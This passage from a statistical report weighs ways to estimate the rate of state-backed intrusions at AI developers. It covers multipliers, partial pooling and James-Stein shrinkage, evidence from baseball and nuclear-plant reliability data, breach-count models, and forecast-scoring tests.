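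For the platforms, Woodward uses a smaller premium of up to 5, because states already target those companies heavily and their base rate reflects it. The same reasoning applies to AI developers. An analyst who applies defense contractors' intrusion rate to AI developers because spies target both, and then triples it for the same reason, counts that targeting twice.

Woodward also decides against formally averaging the results of his methods, since the weights would depend on the same judgments as the methods. He reports each result separately and gives more credence to conclusions that hold under every method.

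### Is a multiplier better founded than a grouping?

With no intrusions and β fixed, applying a multiplier and changing the grouping have the same arithmetic effect, so the choice between them depends on which has better evidence. Woodward acknowledges that his range of 3 to 15 is his own judgment, not based on a formal survey of experts. He cites Salt Typhoon, the 2024 campaign in which Chinese state hackers broke into the wiretapping systems of at least nine US telephone carriers, as evidence against a multiplier near 1. He argues against a multiplier much above 15 because the hackers did not get into every carrier and because the resulting probabilities would look implausibly high. The second reason is partly circular, because it uses a view about the answer to limit an input to the calculation.

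Breaking the multiplier into parts does not make it more certain. Woodward's supplement splits it into extra targeting (3 to 10), extra ways in (1 to 3) and concentration of valuable keys in one place (1 to 4). Their product ranges from 3 to 120, with a central value of about 11, but the medians of the same three factors under the priors elsewhere in the supplement multiply to only 4.7.

His main statistical support comes from Verizon's annual data breach reports, where spies account for a share of breaches 3 to 10 times higher among government and other high-value targets than across all sectors. But a higher share of breaches does not necessarily mean a higher rate of espionage. Suppose two sectors each have 2 espionage breaches per 100 firm-years, and criminals add 8 in the first and 38 in the second. Espionage then makes up 20% of breaches in the first sector and 5% in the second, a fourfold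 difference, even though spies break into both equally often. Even the more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) cannot correct for this, because they come only from victims and so don't show how many firms were not breached.

Espionage's share of manufacturing breaches also varies widely from year to year. According to the technology news site TechInformed, it was 20% in Verizon's 2025 report, up from 3% a year earlier, while the 2025 share across all sectors was 17%. Dividing the first 2025 share by the second gives manufacturers a multiplier of 1.2, and one based on the previous year's manufacturing share would be far lower. Smart Industry's *SMBs, manufacturers are the most vulnerable to cyberattacks, Verizon report finds* gives 15% for manufacturing in the 2026 edition. Chipmakers are manufacturers, so these figures offer little support for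 giving them and similar firms a multiplier of 3 or more.

Other people can check the counts behind a grouping. But those counts reflect everything about the firms they come from, including their defenses and disclosure habits, when the analyst may have chosen the firms only because similar attackers pursue them. A multiplier isolates one difference and gives it a value that others can dispute. The most defensible approach is probably to borrow data from the sector with the best records and use a multiplier for the known differences.

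The estimate then depends heavily on when the multiplier is applied. If AI developers' rates are k times those of comparable technology firms, the multiplier belongs in the prior, before the update. The prior Gamma(α, β) becomes Gamma(α, β/k), and the estimate after t clean years is kα/(β + kt). The next table starts from the invented technology firms, with α = 1 and β = 50. Its last column shows the case where only one intrusion in ten at a developer becomes known and the borrowed rate describes actual intrusions.

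| Multiplier k | Applied after updating | Applied before updating | Applied before, one in ten known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.014 | 0.014 | 0.019 |
| 3 | 0.043 | 0.027 | 0.054 |
| 10 | 0.143 | 0.040 | 0.143 |
| 15 | 0.214 | 0.043 | 0.188 |

Applying a multiplier of 15 after the update gives a rate of 0.214, which would make 20 clean firm-years very unlikely. If the multiplier is applied in the prior instead, the developers' clean record counts as evidence against high rates, and the estimate cannot exceed α/t, or 0.05. A prior with less spread between firms would allow a higher estimate. With α = 2 and β = 100, for example, a multiplier of 15 gives 0.075. If most intrusions stay hidden, the clean record is weak evidence, and nearly the full multiplier still applies.

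A clean record can also change the estimate of the multiplier. Woodward calculates that ten system-years without a serious incident would favor a multiplier of 3 over one of 10 by about 1.5 to 1. For the invented developers, 20 clean firm-years favor 3 over 10 by 2.3 to 1 if every intrusion becomes known, and by 1.25 to 1 if one in ten does. If an analyst initially considers multipliers of 1, 3 and 10 equally likely, the average rate is 0.093 before any record. After 20 clean firm-years, it falls to 0.022 if every intrusion becomes known, and to 0.066 if one in ten does.

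## How well has pooling worked for rare events, and how could it be tested here?

In fields where later data have allowed pooled estimates to be checked, pooling has usually reduced the total error across a group but made some members' estimates worse. AI developers could be among those members, so the size of the worst errors matters.

### Stein's result and the baseball players

Suppose an analyst measures k quantities once each, and every measurement has a normally distributed error of the same size. The obvious estimate of each quantity is its own measurement. In 1961 the statisticians Willard James and Charles Stein published an estimator that does better in total whenever k is at least three:

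estimate = c + (1 − (k − 2)/S) × (x − c)

Here x is the measurement, c is any guess the analyst makes in advance, and S is the sum of the squared distances between the measurements and c, in units where the error variance is 1. The estimates move a long way toward c when S is small and hardly move when S is large. The raw measurements have a total expected squared error of k. The James-Stein estimates always have a lower total, which falls to 2 if every quantity equals c.

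The quantities can be unrelated. An analyst could add bakeries to the list of firms, and the total error would still be lower than with raw measurements. But the theorem covers only the total error, not the error in each firm's estimate.

It also offers little to an analyst with four sectors. When the analyst estimates the center from the data, k − 2 becomes k − 3, so the method needs at least four members. With four, it can remove at most a quarter of the total error, compared with five-sixths for 18 members. Intrusion counts are also too small to have normal errors of equal size.

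Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, recall that the statistician John Tukey expected gains of no more than 10% in practice. They tested the method by predicting the later batting averages of the 18 baseball players mentioned earlier. They chose players with equal numbers of at-bats because the method requires it, and included Roberto Clemente, an exceptional hitter, to make the test harder.

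The estimator kept about a fifth of each player's distance from the group average and treated the rest as luck. Total squared error fell 71%, from 17.56 to 5.01. The estimates improved for 15 players and got worse for three, including Clemente.

Pooling can also change which member looks most at risk. Efron and Morris applied a version of pooling for unequal sample sizes to rates of toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection, in 36 cities in El Salvador. The city with the highest raw rate, 29% above what its residents' ages would predict, also had the least precise data. Pooling reduced its estimated excess to 3.5% and moved it from first place to twelfth.

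### When pooling makes one estimate worse

Efron and Morris calculated that pooling a group of k members can multiply the expected squared error for a single member by as much as about k/4, or about 4.6 for 18 players. To limit this, they cap how far pooling can move any estimate from the member's own record. With a cap of 0.68 standard errors, the worst case falls to about 1.5 times the error without pooling, and the method keeps 80% of the reduction in error that pooling achieves.

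| | First 45 at-bats | Full shrinkage | Capped shrinkage | Rest of season |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clemente's average | 0.400 | 0.290 | 0.351 | 0.346 |
| Munson's average | 0.178 | 0.244 | 0.218 | 0.316 |
| Total squared error, all 18 players | 17.56 | 5.01 | 5.83 | |

The cap almost perfectly corrects the estimate for Clemente, whose early average was high because he was an unusually good hitter, but it worsens the estimate for Thurman Munson, because his early average was low mostly through bad luck.

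A cap would protect AI developers only if their own record already showed that they were unusual. Their record is zero intrusions, so a cap would pull the estimate back toward zero. Counts have a roughly constant standard error of one half on a square-root scale, so a cap of 0.68 standard errors would limit the invented developers to 0.12 expected intrusions in 20 firm-years. That is a rate of 0.006 per firm-year, compared with 0.027 when borrowing from all three sectors. If developers are heavily targeted, the cap would make a low estimate even lower.

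It is possible to work out how unusual the developers would have to be for pooling to do more harm than good. Take the invented chipmaker prior, with an average of 0.04 and a strength of 50 firm-years, and 20 firm-years of the developers' own records. If their true rate is λ, the expected squared errors are

pooled: (50/70)² × (λ − 0.04)² + 20λ/70²

own record alone: λ/20

The two expected errors are equal at λ = 0.01 and λ = 0.16, so pooling has the smaller expected error when the developers' true rate is between a quarter of the chipmakers' average and four times that average. This range is wide, which is why pooling with imperfect comparisons can still help when records are short. But when the developers' rate is well above the chipmakers', the pooled estimate is usually too low. At a true rate of 0.16, it averages 0.074.

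### Pumps, compressors and helicopter blades

The best test of pooling on rare failures comes from American nuclear plants. In *Performance of Empirical Bayes Estimation Techniques Used in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Gribok, Agarwal and Yadav (2018) used records from 1998 to 2000 to estimate how often five kinds of equipment fail at each plant. They then compared the estimates from nine methods with the failure rates each plant recorded from 2001 to 2015.

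Three methods did best, sometimes with about half the typical error of using each plant's own record. They were the James-Stein estimator, complete pooling (which gave every plant the industry average), and a form of empirical Bayes that does not assume a gamma curve. Complete pooling did well even though a statistical test had firmly rejected the idea that all plants shared one rate. Three years of records per plant probably contained so much noise that ignoring real differences caused less error than trying to measure them. The empirical Bayes methods that assumed a gamma curve ranked in the middle, along with the plants' own records. Noninformative priors applied to one plant at a time did worst.

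The gains were uneven. The table compares the form of empirical Bayes without a gamma curve with each plant's own record.

| Equipment | Plants | Plants whose estimate pooling made worse |
|---|---|---|
| Motor-driven pumps | 99 | 33 |
| Accumulators | 34 | 13 |
| Air handling units | 34 | 14 |
| Motor-driven compressors | 29 | 12 |
| Chillers | 22 | 3 |

Overall, pooling made about a third of the estimates worse (75 of 218). Some of those may be due to chance, since the later records used as the truth are also noisy. Gribok and colleagues found that the loss of accuracy can be especially large for plants with unusually many failures, and that nobody can tell in advance which plants pooling will harm. They recommend pooling for accuracy across the industry, but advise anyone interested in a single plant to consider every available method. They left the accuracy of the intervals around the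 estimates to future work, although an AI developer's security planner would care about the upper limit at least as much as the estimate.

Tests of the two-stage models used in German and Swedish reliability databases show that the results depend more on the choice of curve when few plants contribute. Bunea and colleagues rebuilt the German calculation from public information and ran it on several sets of records. For 12 plants with 18 failures between them, switching from a gamma to a log-normal curve lowered the median failure rate by 28%. For three plants with a single failure, which is closer to the AI developers' position, the switch lowered it by two-thirds.

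They also found that Vaurio's simpler empirical Bayes method, from 1987, understates the risk when a plant's own failure rate is low and the other plants' rates are high. AI developers would be in that position if grouped with defense contractors.

Engineers have also used pooling for machines with little data. Dardeno, Worden and colleagues (2023), in *On the hierarchical Bayesian modelling of frequency response functions*, modeled how four helicopter blades vibrate, because changes in vibration can reveal damage. They gave the model plenty of data on two blades and deliberately little on the other two. Pooling the four blades left less uncertainty about the two with little data than modeling each blade separately. They cite similar gains for truck fleets and wind turbines. Fronczyk, Dickinson and Freeman, in *Improving Reliability Estimates with Bayesian Hierarchical Models*, apply hierarchical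 models to weapons, whose tests are often short and produce few failures.

The blades were nominally identical, however. Dardeno and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which the natural frequencies of carbon-fiber tubes of the same design varied by up to 4%. Intrusion rates at a chipmaker and an AI developer could easily differ by a factor of four. In a second part of the blade study, which is more relevant to firms that differ in known ways, the researchers measured one blade at several temperatures, modeled how temperature affects vibration, and used that relationship to predict behavior at temperatures absent from the model's data. Doing the same for intrusions would require a reliable relationship between a firm's traits and its intrusion rate, which nobody has measured for state-backed attacks.

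### Models of cyber incidents

Researchers have fitted related models to data breaches at levels ranging from a whole country to a single organization. Berkeley Lab's *Is Your Digital Information More at Risk Today than 10 Years Ago?* reports that Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest found no growth in the size or frequency of US breaches over a decade. Their study grouped breaches nationally, so it gives no rate for any one firm or sector.

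A total can also look stable while one part of it grows. *The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy* counted breaches of more than 50,000 records from 2007 to early 2015. The US rate was stable, but the fitted rate for the rest of the world rose from 1.6 a month to 3.2. When the study combined all countries, the upward trend was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.13). State-backed intrusions at AI developers could likewise rise without visibly changing a national count.

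Ikegami and Kikuchi, in *Modeling the Risk of Data Breach Incidents at the Firm Level*, argue that models of combined data are too general to apply to a particular firm. They instead modeled 391 Japanese organizations separately, each with more than three breaches between 2005 and 2018, and forecast a date by which each had a 70% chance of another breach. Only 55% of the breaches came by the forecast date, so the forecasts were overconfident. The true share may be even lower, because the test left out organizations still waiting for their next breach.

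Ikegami and Kikuchi estimated that the chance of a breach in the next year averaged 11% across all organizations, but they assumed that this chance was zero for those with no reported breaches.

Partial pooling lies between these extremes. Sun and Lu (2022), in *A Generalized Linear Mixed Model for Data Breaches and Its Application*, modeled the number of US breaches by type of breach, type of organization, location and time. They found that location and type of business both mattered, and judged the model effective for analyzing breach counts. Sun (2024), in *Comprehensive Statistical Modeling of Cyber Risks and Analysis of Data Breaches*, develops the approach for quarterly counts and checks it with simulations and goodness-of-fit measures. Such checks can show that the calculations work and that the model fits its own data, but not how well it would predict breaches at a kind of organization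 absent from that data, which an analyst of AI developers needs to know.

*Cyber Risk* (Lopez, Denuit and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the Casualty Actuarial Society, uses a model much like the three-level one described earlier. Each company's rate of insurance claims includes one effect shared with others in its country and another shared with others in its sector. Lopez and colleagues found too little public data to fit the model properly, so they generated synthetic data, using a survey by the insurer Hiscox as a benchmark. An analyst can use synthetic data to check whether a method recovers the rates used to generate it, but not whether those rates are realistic. Lopez and colleagues consider the survey biased, partly because Hiscox does not explain how it chose the companies.

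Their model also focuses on criminal attacks, as most cyber insurance does. The insurance market Lloyd's of London has asked its members to exclude state-sponsored attacks from their policies. If insurers refuse to pay for such attacks, few will appear in their claims data, even if their record-keeping improves.

No published study appears to pool state-backed intrusions across defense contractors, chipmakers, large technology firms and AI developers. Nobody has therefore measured such a model's accuracy, although several tests are possible.

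### Predicting a sector from the others

An analyst can hide one sector's intrusions, predict them from the other sectors, and compare the prediction with the actual count. The table shows this test on the invented data, with the between-sector spread τ set at 0.5 and differences between firms in the same sector again ignored.

| Hidden sector | Firm-years | Predicted intrusions | Approximate 95% range | Actual intrusions |
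|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense contractors | 200 | 6 | 0 to 23 | 12 |
| Chipmakers | 150 | 5 | 0 to 21 | 6 |
| Large technology firms | 250 | 12 | 2 to 46 | 5 |

All three counts fall within their ranges, but the ranges are so wide that the model was almost certain to pass. To be useful, the test needs more sectors, more intrusions, or both.

The real counts allow a cruder test. The FBI counted nine intrusions in 79 firm-years at transport contractors. At that rate, large technology firms would have had 22 intrusions in about 195 firm-years, but they disclosed three. If the two groups shared one rate and the same method of counting, a split at least this uneven would happen about once in 800 times. Complete pooling therefore fails, although differences in how the intrusions were counted could explain much of the gap, and the records are also a decade apart.

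Ordinary data breaches would provide many more test cases. For example, an analyst could leave out the data on hospitals and predict their breach rate from universities, banks and retailers, then repeat this for every other industry. This would show how large the errors usually are when a model predicts the rate for a new industry. It would also provide the estimate of τ from ordinary breaches suggested earlier.

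### Planting an unusual sector

In a simulation, an analyst can choose the true intrusion rates, generate random counts from them, and check whether the model recovers those rates. The cancer researchers discussed earlier tested their methods this way. For intrusions, the most important case to simulate is one in which AI developers suffer many more intrusions than the firms whose data help estimate their rate.

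The gamma-Poisson model is simple enough that we can calculate the results exactly. The next table uses the chipmaker prior again and assumes that we have 20 firm-years of records for the developers and that every intrusion is known.

| Developers' true rate | Average pooled estimate | How often the 95% upper limit is too low |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.040 | never |
| 0.08 | 0.051 | 20% |
| 0.12 | 0.063 | 57% |
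| 0.20 | 0.086 | 89% |

An upper limit with a stated 95% chance of exceeding the true rate should rarely be too low. But if developers suffer three times as many intrusions as chipmakers, the limit is too low more often than not. The pooled estimate still has a smaller expected squared error in that case than an estimate based only on the developers' own record. An analyst who tested only the estimates would therefore conclude that the model worked, even though a planner relying on the upper limit would usually plan for too few intrusions.

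The mixture described earlier, which gives developers an even chance of having a rate separate from the pool, does better. When their true rate is 0.12, its estimate averages about 0.10 instead of 0.063. When their true rate is 0.04, its estimate averages 0.046, so it adds little error if developers turn out to resemble the other firms. An analyst could repeat the test with only one intrusion in ten becoming known, which would show how much the mixture still helps when the developers' record contains almost no information.

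### Counting the firms with no intrusions

A fitted model also predicts how many firms should have no intrusions, how many should have one, and so on. If it predicts too few firms with none, the firms probably differ more than the model allows.

The FBI notified the 79 transport contractors of 20 events in one year, and 63 of the companies had none. If every company had the same rate, we would expect 61 to have no events. If rates instead followed a gamma distribution, with the prior strength of 6 firm-years suggested by the repeat events, we would expect 62 or 63. One year of records therefore cannot distinguish complete pooling from partial pooling.

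Following the same companies for longer would help distinguish a common rate from the gamma curve. After ten years at steady rates, about 6 of the 79 companies would have no event under a common rate, compared with about 18 under the gamma curve. The Defense Department's mandatory reports now cover more than ten years, so officials who knew which companies had to report could run this test. They would have to allow for changes in reporting, because a company that never reports would look the same as one that never had an intrusion.

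### Separating a 2% rate from a 4% rate

The most direct test is to publish forecasts before each year begins and score them afterward. The usual choice for rare events is the logarithmic score, the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what happened. Suppose one forecaster gives each developer a 2% chance of an intrusion in the coming year and another gives 4%. A year without an intrusion at one firm favors the lower forecast by log(0.98/0.96), or about 0.02. An intrusion favors the higher forecast by log 2, or about 0.69, so one intrusion offsets about 34 firm-years without one.

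Telling the two forecasts apart reliably would take about 450 firm-years, over which we would expect 9 intrusions at an annual rate of 2% and 18 at 4%. An analyst who chose the higher rate after seeing 15 or more intrusions, and the lower rate otherwise, would be wrong about 4% of the time if the true rate was 2% and about 21% of the time if it was 4%. Five AI developers would take 90 years to accumulate 450 firm-years. A fixed list of 100 firms across all the sectors would take 4.5 years, but it would test only the average rate across the list, and that forecast could be right even if the one for AI developers was wrong. If only one intrusion in ten becomes known, both periods would be ten times as long.

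Larger disagreements are easier to settle. With the real counts, the estimated rate for AI developers ranged from 0.013 when pooled with large technology firms to 0.21 when pooled with the Senate committee's total for contractors. Telling those two rates apart would take about 15 more firm-years, which is five calendar years for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, provided that every intrusion becomes known and the rates hold steady. Two or more intrusions in that time would point to the higher rate. Testing forecasts could therefore rule out one of the extremes long before it could show whether the annual probability was above or below 4%.

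Forecasters would need to decide in advance which firms to include and how to count intrusions, including how to treat cases where nobody has proved that a state was responsible. They would also need to revise old scores as new cases came to light, because some intrusions, like the one at NXP, take years to become widely known. A forecast that looked accurate at the end of its year could later turn out to be wrong.
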